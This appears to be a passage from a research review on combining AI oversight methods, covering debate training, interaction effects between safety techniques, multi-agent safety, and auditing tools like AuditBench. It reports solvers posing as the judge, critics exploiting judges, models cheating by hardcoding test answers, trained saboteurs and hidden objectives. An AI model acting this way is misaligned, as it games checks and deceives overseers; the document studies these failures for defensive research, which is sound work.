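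A fall in reliability alone would be ambiguous, because a better solver's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. The transcripts helped resolve this by showing that the solver had learned to insert comments posing as the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

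The judge's weights never changed, so a team that had retested it on the solver's original solutions would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the judge, but it appeared only on the kind of solution that training had taught the solver to write.

When training included a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with the true answers as the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The gain of 2 points is modest, and the 77.3% figure comes from a single run. The steadier accuracy matters more when a developer has no correct answers to show when to stop training.

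Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. They report that in preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. They consider this the likely default result of debate training with current models. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

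### Replacing parts of a jointly trained system

The DeepMind researchers also examined the solver, critic and judge individually. They matched solvers from one stage of training with critics from slightly earlier or later stages. Against a fixed opponent, the critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the solver for about 40%, when accuracy also levelled off. The win rate between current versions could not have shown this, since it would stay level if both improved at the same pace.

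In another experiment, the researchers investigated why the critic had stopped improving. They froze the solver and trained the critic with the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict. The main obstacle therefore seems to have been persuading the judge, whose verdicts may have been too noisy or too resistant to argument.

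They traced one fault to the reward rather than to any component. Some critics were told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while others were told to find the strongest case against the solver. After training, both kinds attacked and nitpicked in the same way, so rewriting the instructions again would probably have achieved little.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training at all. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, Kenton and colleagues got results similar to or worse than those with no critic, and concluded that the solver and critic had to train together. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* that improving only the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. They selected the best of many sampled answers instead of retraining the models, so their solvers had less opportunity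 to learn a fixed critic's blind spots.

### A critic that exploited the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a similar system and found a different failure. Their solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, and their judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. When each side had two turns, the solver's accuracy rose during training, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

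Reward and accuracy therefore diverged in the opposite direction from DeepMind's runs without a critic, and the transcripts again showed how. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it called a solution correct in its first turn and then attacked it in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

The researchers also ran the system with a judge as capable as the debaters. The same trend appeared, though more slowly and less severely. They mainly blamed the rules of the debate, which give the critic the last word and reward it only for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong. Ng similarly concludes that a pipeline's design is at fault if every component does about as well as a person could with the same inputs but the whole pipeline still does much worse than a person.

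Those two rules cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's main debate had both and its judge held up much better. DeepMind limited its critics to 150 words, while Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The word limit could plausibly explain the difference, since DeepMind's own critics took over without one. But the teams also used different models and problems, and the Qwen model could solve most of its problems before training. Wells and colleagues also ran each version with only one random seed. Repeating their experiment with a 100-word limit and no other change would test the word-limit explanation.

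The two teams also disagree less about the critic's behaviour than their main results suggest. DeepMind's critics used bold type and capital letters too. DeepMind would keep only the solver's first answer after training, so it accepts a critic that lies as long as the solver improves. A team that wanted to use the critic's objections to inform people would have to treat the same behaviour as a failure.

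### What fault-finding requires

Although DeepMind's solver and critic share every weight, the researchers could still locate faults because the two roles exchanged written text, could play against older versions of each other, and worked on problems with known answers. Nushi and colleagues similarly needed a pipeline with outputs that people could read, parts they could replace, and a way to tell whether the final caption was good.

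Designers can build these features into other joint systems. Waymo's jointly trained driving model produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which make errors visible but not necessarily easy to trace to a component. The model's parts also exchange learned vectors, so correcting the list of objects might not change the car's path.

Ground truth is the hardest requirement for oversight to meet. When Chen and colleagues withheld the correct outcome from the investigating model, its accuracy fell from 66% to 59% in identifying the agent responsible and from 30% to 26% in identifying the step. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a fault in a data-generating pipeline that passed four robustness checks, none of which compared the output with a known answer. When the researchers planted the same type of fault in a dataset with known answers, a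 mechanical check caught it at once. They tested only one fault, but the case shows that a system can look consistent under several checks and still be wrong.

Oracle replacement also requires someone to supply the perfect output. Ng warns that parts of his method stop working on tasks that people cannot do well themselves. For citation, a careful reader can usually find the best passage in a document. But a perfect judge is available only where the answer is known, and nobody can write out the correct description of a model's activations. Interpretability researchers can work around this by planting a known fault, as Anthropic did when it deliberately misaligned a model and had AI auditors look for its motive.

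For tasks without answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring progress with a stronger judge that is not used in training. This would expose a mistake by the weaker judge only if the stronger judge did not make it too.

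## When one technique changes the effect of another

In the invented debate system above, perfect citation adds 4 points with an ordinary judge and 9 with a perfect one. This 5-point difference is an interaction effect, the amount by which one technique's effect changes when another is present. Researchers can test each oversight method alone and roughly add up the results if interactions are small, but when they are large, a method that works alone may do nothing or cause harm in combination with others.

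### How to measure an interaction

The basic experiment has four conditions: neither technique, *A* alone, *B* alone and both. If *Y* is the score in each condition, then

interaction = *Y*<sub>both</sub> − *Y*<sub>A</sub> − *Y*<sub>B</sub> + *Y*<sub>neither</sub>

For the debate system, the formula gives 97 − 74 − 88 + 70 = 5. This is the effect of *A* when *B* is present (*Y*<sub>both</sub> − *Y*<sub>B</sub>) minus its effect when *B* is absent (*Y*<sub>A</sub> − *Y*<sub>neither</sub>). Swapping *A* and *B* gives the same number.

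Whether one technique appears to change the effect of another depends on the scale used to measure the effects. Suppose each of two detectors catches 60% of a model's bad outputs, and together they catch 84%. Adding their separate rates predicts an impossible 120%, so on this scale the interaction is 84 − 120 = −36 points, which looks like severe interference. If their misses are independent, which researchers would have to check, both detectors miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of bad outputs, so together they should catch 84%. On a scale that multiplies miss rates, the interaction is therefore zero. Anyone who claims synergy, meaning a combined result better than the separate ones predict, has to say how they made the prediction.

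A change of scale can't remove every interaction. If *A* raises the score without *B* and lowers it with *B*, it does so on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions*, which is about experiments on web products, gives the example of an advertisement whose red text might work well on a grey background but is unreadable on a red one. Reversals like this matter most in practice because they change which option a team should choose.

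### What it costs to test for interactions

Four methods make 6 pairs and 16 combinations, including the one that uses none of them. If the order in which they are applied also matters, there are 65 possibilities.

Each test also needs more data than a test of one method. Suppose researchers divide *N* cases equally among the four conditions, and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. The average score in each condition has a variance of 4σ²/*N*. The main effect of *A* is the average of the two conditions with *A* minus the average of the two without it. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies by chance, is 2σ/√*N*. The interaction adds two of the four averages and subtracts the other two, without halving them, so its standard error is 4σ/√*N*. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect therefore takes four times as many cases.

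In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman gets the larger figure of 16 by assuming that an interaction is typically half as large as a main effect. Halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it. A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same growth for medical research, where the total sample required rises from 664 to 2,656 when the interaction halves, and to 10,624 when it halves again.

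If a judge is right about 70% of the time, researchers would need about 2,600 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point main effect, about 10,500 for a 5-point interaction, and about 42,000 for a 2.5-point interaction. Few teams could pay human judges for the larger experiments, but AI judges make them affordable. Using the same questions in all four conditions reduces the number of judgements needed, because differences in difficulty between questions then largely cancel out.

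Testing every pair of techniques may still not be enough. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects faked medical images and repeatedly revises itself. In one round it adopted seven changes together, each safe on its own. Its balance between real and fake images then reversed, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten further rounds did not fix this.

### When order matters

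The formula has a single condition for "both", but when techniques alter the same model one after another, there may be two, one for each order. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of three kinds of alteration, mostly on Llama-3 8B, a small open model. Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a model's answers. Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge. Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model, by deleting some of its weights (pruning) or storing them less precisely (quantization).

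The researchers applied each pair in both orders. Their results imply these scores out of 100 for how well the edited facts survived:

| Editing method | Combined with | Better order | Other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Pruning (Wanda) | 95 | 71 |
| Fine-tuning | Quantization (GPTQ) | 79 | 43 |
| Fine-tuning | Unlearning (gradient difference) | 99 | 32 |
| Fine-tuning | Unlearning (RMU) | 100 | 99 |

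No simple rule gives the right order. Pruning a model before editing it was generally better than the reverse. With quantization, editing first was better for GPTQ, but compressing first was better for AWQ. Unlearning usually worked best before compression. Both unlearning methods in the table can leave the edits almost intact, but order matters much more for one than for the other, so a result for one method doesn't carry over to others of its kind.

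A general test of ability would have missed much of this. When MEMIT was combined with Wanda, the order made no measurable difference to the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but it changed the edits' score by 24 points. A developer who checks a safety change and then compresses the model for release may wrongly rely on the earlier check. Kolbeinsson and colleagues worked with small models, so the effects may differ in size in the largest ones, but repeating the check after compression takes little effort.

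### Why defences conflict

Protecting a model against one danger can expose it to another. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of such side effects, gives the example of adversarial training. This technique trains a model on deliberately manipulated inputs so that it learns to resist them, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

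In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) studied what happens when developers apply two defences in turn, and identified two causes of conflict. One is that the later defence removes something the earlier one relies on. For example, the owner of a dataset can watermark it by adding a small white patch to some of the images, so that any model trained on them reacts to the patch in a recognisable way. The watermark is a backdoor, a technique attackers also use to plant hidden behaviour. In tests on pictures of clothing, the researchers could always detect the watermark when they combined it with a method that only inspects the finished model, but never after they fine-tuned the model to remove backdoors.

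The other cause is that a later change to the whole model overwrites an earlier one. DeepSeek described similar forgetting in models trained on one skill after another.

Duddu and colleagues turned these causes into Def\Con, a short series of questions for predicting whether two defences will conflict without running them together. They compared it with the common rule of thumb that two defences are compatible if developers apply them at different stages (to the training data, during training, or to the finished model). They tested both methods on 30 pairs that nobody had tried before. Eight pairs conflicted, meaning that at least one defence did worse in the pair than alone on at least one of two image datasets.

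Def\Con correctly classified all 22 compatible pairs and 5 of the 8 conflicting ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two success rates, was 81%. Adjusting the settings of one conflicting pair then made it compatible, as Def\Con had predicted, which raised balanced accuracy to 86%. The rule of thumb identified 16 of the 22 compatible pairs and none of the conflicts, for a balanced accuracy of 36%. Random guessing would average 50%.

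The two causes don't explain every conflict. Def\Con predicted that a model could keep the benefits of adversarial training after being pruned to remove backdoors, but accuracy under attack fell from 77% to 46% on the clothing pictures and from 37% to zero on faces. Duddu and colleagues suspect that some weights serve both purposes. They left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, the arrangement most like joint training, and tested only small image classifiers.

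The first cause nevertheless has a close parallel in oversight. Training that penalises incriminating thoughts can remove the evidence that a chain-of-thought monitor relies on, as in OpenAI's finding above. The two methods operate at different stages, so someone applying the rule of thumb would have judged them compatible.

### When a better component makes the system worse

The effect of replacing a component with a better one also depends on the rest of the system. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found cases where improving one component makes a later one worse, even after engineers retrain the later one to suit its new input. The system they studied estimates distances from a pair of camera images and uses them to detect cars and pedestrians.

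Changing the distance estimator's training goal cut its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but one car detector's precision score then fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100. The new estimator was better at close range, where its error dropped from 1.32 to 1.21, but worse beyond 40 metres, where it rose from 1.12 to 1.20. Most cars were far away, so the estimator had improved at distances where there were fewer cars.

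Pedestrian detection got worse for a different reason. One detector's score dropped from 34.4 to 27.6 with the better estimator, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the estimates had improved. The detector's training data also included distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier, and this seems to have distorted what it learned about how pedestrians look. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the better estimator raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2. Changing the detector's training data therefore reversed the estimator's effect.

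Wu and colleagues also describe two constructed examples. In one, which resembles the correction cascades described earlier, a later component has learned to rely on errors that cancel out, so correcting one of the errors makes that component perform worse. In the other, one component improves by becoming identical to its partner, and the system loses the information that only the old version provided. An oversight team could cause this by retraining a probe on a judge's verdicts. The probe might become more accurate on average while detecting less and less that the judge misses.

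Better depth estimates were still worth pursuing, since the car detector scored 68.1 with perfect ones. A team working on one component can therefore have the right long-term goal and still make the whole system worse with its next release.

### Debate and its judge

The contrast noted earlier between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 as debate judges looks like an interaction. It comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 study in which judges chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. A *p*-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below .05.

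| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Debate probably affects GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 differently. GPT-5.2 gained 5.6 points and Claude lost 6.3, a difference of about 12. A rough 95% interval for that difference is 3 to 21 points, calculated from the *p*-values and treating the two judges' results as independent. This direct comparison is the right test. Only GPT-5.2's change is significant, but that doesn't show that debate helps GPT-5.2 and does nothing to Claude. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists this kind of inference among the common mistakes in studies of interactions. The evidence that debate harms Claude is still weak by itself, and choosing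 one judge that improved and one that got worse from several tends to exaggerate the difference between them. The contrast with Gemma, which debate reduced to guessing, is too large for that to explain.

The study did test one interaction directly, by having panels of seven AI judges discuss the question among themselves after the debate. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models with different assigned personas, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of identical models. The two changes differed by 8.9 points, which was highly statistically significant. In panels of three judges, the difference was 4.1 points and could have been due to chance.

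Averaging over judges can hide opposite effects. Debate raised Claude's accuracy from 91% to 93% when the researchers instructed it to hold a correct general belief about the topic, but lowered it from 13% to 8% when they gave it a false belief. Averaged across both groups, debate appeared to have almost no effect.

### Safe agents in less safe teams

How a model behaves on its own can also be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to choose a compromise. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

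Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmers, all running the same model. The team's safety score was about 59 points lower than the single agent's with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but about 1 point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The effect of working in a team depended on both the model and the task.

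The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts, ran the complete program less often and were less likely to repair a harm they had noticed. In the sepsis task, a single agent averaged 24.1 points more than a team. This advantage shrank to 3.9 points after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. One weakness is that the model labelling these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for each label. For the news task, the explanation held consistently for only one model.

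Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems. Two other measures did better: making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, and having the manager write a document of safety requirements. Their effects on the sepsis task, in points relative to an ordinary team, form a two-by-two experiment:

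| | No safety lead | Safety lead |
|---|---|---|
| No safety document | 0 | +26.4 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +31.8 |

The interaction is 31.8 − 26.4 − 15.2 + 0 = −9.8 points. Srinivasan and colleagues don't report how uncertain that figure is, and with about 30 runs for each model in each condition, it could be far off. Even if the interaction is real, it doesn't have to mean that the two measures interfere with each other. The document seems to work by making agents more cautious, with little effect on who takes responsibility. But the lead alone had already brought the team slightly above the single agent, so there may have been less left to gain.

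Despite the negative interaction, the combination was the most reliable arrangement across models. But each safeguard helps less when the other is already in place. The document improves results by 15.2 points for a team with no safety lead, but by only 5.4 for a team that already has one. A manager deciding whether to add a second safeguard needs the smaller number, which can't be found by testing the document alone.

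### Are most interactions small enough to ignore?

Practitioners disagree about how common serious interactions are, partly because they work on different kinds of systems. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the company's Gemini models are hard to change because a single set of weights has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements, including safety, following instructions, speed and competence in many languages. He said a change meant to improve safety "will have random downstream knock-on effects" on the other requirements. Filters outside the model are easier to update, though they can't solve every problem.

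Shah gave no measurements, and he also used the point to explain why his company makes only a few safety changes at a time. But he has direct experience with such changes, and the results on editing, unlearning and compression support his claim that changes to the same weights often interfere with one another.

The best evidence that interactions are rare comes from Microsoft, which runs hundreds of experiments a day on its products and lets the same users take part in several. It examined every pair of experiments running on one day in each of four products. Three products showed no sign of interaction. In the fourth, Microsoft detected interactions in 1 of every 50,000 combinations of a pair and a measurement, and none involved a change that clearly helped in one condition and clearly harmed in the other. The method could have missed small interactions, such as a feature that adds 10% in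 one condition and 11% in another. Microsoft argues that these rarely matter, because the usual question is whether to release the feature.

In oversight too, an interaction is safe to ignore if it wouldn't change what anyone decides. Small interactions are also common outside software. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, an article for psychologists, lists the often small size of interactions as one reason they are hard to detect. Even among defences that act on the same model, 22 of Duddu and colleagues' 30 pairs were compatible.

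Microsoft's finding doesn't transfer easily, though. A new ranking of search results and a new page layout have little to do with each other, and most such changes probably have small effects. Gelman and his co-author Jennifer Hill, quoted in *interaction effects* (2022), observe that inputs with large main effects also tend to have large interactions. Researchers choose oversight methods that they hope will have large effects, and they aim several at the same failures. In many designs, every method's output also passes through the same judge. Interactions can also help, as when one auditing tool shows where to point another, and a team that ignored them would miss those gains.

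Large interactions take far fewer judgements to detect than small ones, so sample size is a weaker reason to skip these tests than it seems. With a judge who is right 70% of the time, detecting a 5-point interaction takes around 10,500 judgements, but detecting a 30-point one, roughly the difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemma as judges of a debate, takes only about 300. The interactions that need the most judgements are mostly too small to change a decision. A team can run a modest test on the pairs it has reason to suspect, such as two methods that alter the same weights, or one that removes what the other relies on, and accept that it will miss other interactions.

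## What combinations gain and separate work misses

A pair of oversight methods can do better than either one alone for three reasons. The methods may catch different failures, so together they cover more cases. Using both may simply mean checking twice, which gives a second chance to catch what one check missed. Or one method may make the other work better, which is synergy. A team can get the benefit of checking twice by rerunning the method it already has, so combining methods is justified only if it adds coverage or synergy.

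### Telling the gains apart

If one run of a check finds a failure with probability *p*, and runs are independent, then *n* runs find it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Two runs of a check that finds the failure 30% of the time will therefore find it 51% of the time. Two different methods that each find it 30% of the time and together reach 51% have no demonstrated advantage over running one of them twice. To show that combining methods improves coverage, researchers have to compare one run of each method with two runs of the better one.

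If method *A* finds a particular failure with probability *a* and method *B* finds it with probability *b*, then one independent run of each finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), while two independent runs of *A* find it with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>2</sup>. A different method is most valuable when *a* is close to zero, because repeating *A* then achieves almost nothing.

Repeating a judgment also stops helping after a few tries. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same debates several times and took the majority verdict. Three votes raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, and further votes added nothing. When the judge saw only a consultant's argument for one side, voting lowered accuracy slightly. A majority vote can cancel random errors, but it can't correct an error the judge makes every time because the same argument misleads it.

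Improving one method may add little to what a group of methods covers. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used five language models to look for faults in a set of biology tasks for testing AI agents. With summaries of how agents had attempted the tasks, one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, identified 66.7% of the known faults, up from 45.8%. The share that at least one of the five models identified rose only from 83.3% to 87.5%, because just one of the faults was new to the group.

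To establish synergy, researchers must apply *B* to the same cases with and without *A*, keeping the effort and scoring the same. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses this design for a method that amplifies a model's hidden preferences, such as a liking for owls. Automated auditors examine the model before and after amplification, with the same instructions and success criterion, so any consistent change in their success rate comes from the amplification.

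### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on auditing tools in *AuditBench* (February 2026). They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, and tested how often an AI agent could identify the behaviours. Examples include inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two models learned it from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from invented documents that described it. One model in each pair then received stronger training than the other to avoid confessing.

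The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it also had one other tool. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the true behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 896 times, with 16 runs on every model.

Three of the tools gave the agent unusual ways to get text from a model. Prefilling let the agent write the opening words of the model's reply. User sampling made the model write the user's next message, and text completion made it continue raw text outside any conversation. The researchers also built a "scaffolded" version of each tool, in which an auxiliary model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs and the tool returned all the results together.

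| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

A team that had tested text completion alone would probably have abandoned it, since it did no better than chat. With an auxiliary model to supply inputs, it became the best of all the tools. The gain may come from the variety and volume of those inputs rather than from synergy with text completion, since the researchers didn't give the agent an auxiliary model that wrote varied inputs for ordinary chat. The auxiliary model's work also didn't count toward the 25,000-token limit, which applied only to what the agent wrote.

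The gain also depended on how the models had acquired their behaviours. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. Models trained on documents may be especially likely to reveal what they learned when continuing a document. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

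### Why good tools can fail to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigating agent, checking whether the tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

Agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped by taking these choices away from the agent.

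Noisy tools also distract agents. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads instead of continuing a productive line of questioning.

Agents can also have good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks activations into labelled features, found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

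Agents sometimes did use such evidence well. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of the models in 1 of 16 runs, a rate at which it would need about 11 independent runs for an even chance of identifying it at least once. With the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards questions about AI policy, it succeeded in 8 of 16. However, with scaffolded text completion it succeeded in 15 of 16 without access to the model's internals, so interpretability helped here but was not necessary.

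Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest the gap may narrow as agents improve. Until then, a team that develops an auditing tool separately can learn whether the tool's output is informative, but not whether it will help an investigator.

### Coverage lost in combination

Petri is an automated auditor that holds many conversations with a model and scores them for worrying behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it in advance and gave their agent summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations, in addition to the chat access to the model it already had.

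The summaries helped the agent identify some behaviours but made it worse at identifying others. With them, it identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. Overall, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% with the summaries.

The agent relied too heavily on the summaries. In runs where it read them, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which had little to do with the planted behaviours.

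A team could avoid this distraction by running two agents separately, one with the summaries and one without, and pooling their guesses. The reported rates allow a rough estimate of how often at least one of two runs would succeed:

| Two separate runs | Deference | Animal welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only, twice | 46.1% | 99.6% | 72.8% |
| With summaries, twice | 87.1% | 82.2% | 84.6% |
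| One of each | 73.6% | 97.4% | 85.5% |

One run of each beats two chat-only runs by almost 13 points in coverage, but beats two runs with summaries by less than one point. These estimates treat runs as independent and the four models with each behaviour as equally hard, and two runs also make 20 guesses instead of ten. The two behaviours are extreme examples, so the averages are a poor guide to the other 12. Still, the estimates show that the apparent gain from combining methods can depend heavily on which method researchers repeat for comparison.

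### Access and effort in auditing games

Earlier auditing games also don't show whether combining methods matters more than skill, access or effort. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 game in which teams of people tried to identify a model's secret objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found it. Four teams are too few to settle the question, and nobody can play again after learning the answer.

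AI agents can replay the game from the same starting point any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that investigated the same model with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. The agent succeeded in 13% of single runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

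Repetition alone could explain that increase, without any synergy between runs. Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would produce at least one success about 43% of the time. The combining agent would still have to recognise the right answer, and it may have contributed more than that.

Access to the model's internals and training data also seems to have mattered, since Anthropic calls interpretability and the data search key to winning. AuditBench found less benefit from interpretability. One possible reason is that interpretability tools helped in AuditBench mainly on models given document training, which Sheshadri and colleagues based on the method used for the 2025 game. Anthropic also used the game both to develop its agents and to test them, so the agents' success rate may overstate how well they would do on other models.

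Synergy is more plausible in an auditing game from January 2026. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two harmless ones for comparison. An automated auditor generated thousands of test conversations, but its summary reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher then read some of the conversations the auditor had scored as most concerning and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

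The auditor had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher could recover the evidence in two hours only because the scores showed where to look. Treutlein and colleagues did not test the researcher without the scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The game also had only one human auditor, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

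### What quotations add to a debate

The main results from the debates about science-fiction stories do not isolate the effect of checked quotations, but an additional experiment by Khan and colleagues does. They ran debate and consultancy with arguments only, with quotations only, and with both, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

The judge was least accurate when it saw only arguments, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Adding quotations to the arguments helped, but the judge was most accurate when it saw quotations alone.

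The opponent is still useful, because in a debate with quotations only, two rivals choose the passages and the judge sees evidence for both answers. The harm came from the debaters' own prose, which helped the side with the wrong answer persuade the judge. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they considered them a more natural format for human readers.

They did not repeat the test with people, but earlier experiments suggest something similar. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people written arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about a text they had not read. The arguments didn't improve accuracy, but passages that other people had selected from the text did. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022),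 adding counter-arguments made no difference either.

Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without any help, so debate with quotations can help people. We don't yet know how much of that 28-point gain would remain if the judges saw only the quotations. A team that developed citation separately from debate could find out with little effort by showing people the quoted passages from existing debates without the arguments.

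### Six improvements in one system

Research on game-playing programs offers a more complete example of how to study a combination. DQN, a program from DeepMind, learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Researchers then published many separate improvements to it, and Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six of them:

- Double Q-learning corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate future rewards.
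- Prioritised replay returns more often to experiences that have more to teach.
- Multi-step learning uses the rewards from several moves at once.
- Distributional learning predicts the range of possible rewards instead of the average.
- Dueling networks estimate the value of a situation separately from the value of each action.
- Noisy networks add randomness that encourages exploration.

The table gives median scores over 57 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert's average score:

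| Program | Median score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 79% |
| DQN with double Q-learning | 117% |
| DQN with noisy networks | 118% |
| DQN with double Q-learning and prioritised replay | 140% |
| DQN with double Q-learning and dueling networks | 151% |
| DQN with distributional learning | 164% |
| Rainbow, with all six | 223% |

Rainbow passed the best final score of every other program after 44 million of its 200 million frames of play, so extra practice doesn't explain its lead. But it shows no sign of synergy when compared with the sum of the separate gains. Adding the gains in the table to DQN's score gives 298%, which is 75 points above Rainbow's score even without counting multi-step learning. Medians don't add up exactly, and some of the scores come from other papers, but a gap that large suggests that the improvements overlapped.

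Hessel and colleagues then removed the components one at a time. Removing either prioritised replay or multi-step learning sharply reduced performance, and the full program beat each of those reduced versions in 53 of the 57 games. Removing dueling networks made no significant difference overall. Removing double Q-learning also made little difference, although adding it to DQN had raised the score by 38 points. Rainbow's distributional component limited predicted rewards to a fixed range, and the researchers suspect that this already counteracted the overestimation that double Q-learning corrects.

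Separate work can miss redundancy between components. Tests of double Q-learning on the original DQN, for example, did not reveal that another component would make it largely redundant. Removing one component at a time can also mislead, because if two components solve the same problem, removing either one does little harm and both look dispensable. Testing all 64 subsets of the components would reveal this, but at about ten days per game on the hardware of the time, running every subset once on all 57 games would have taken a single processor about 100 years.

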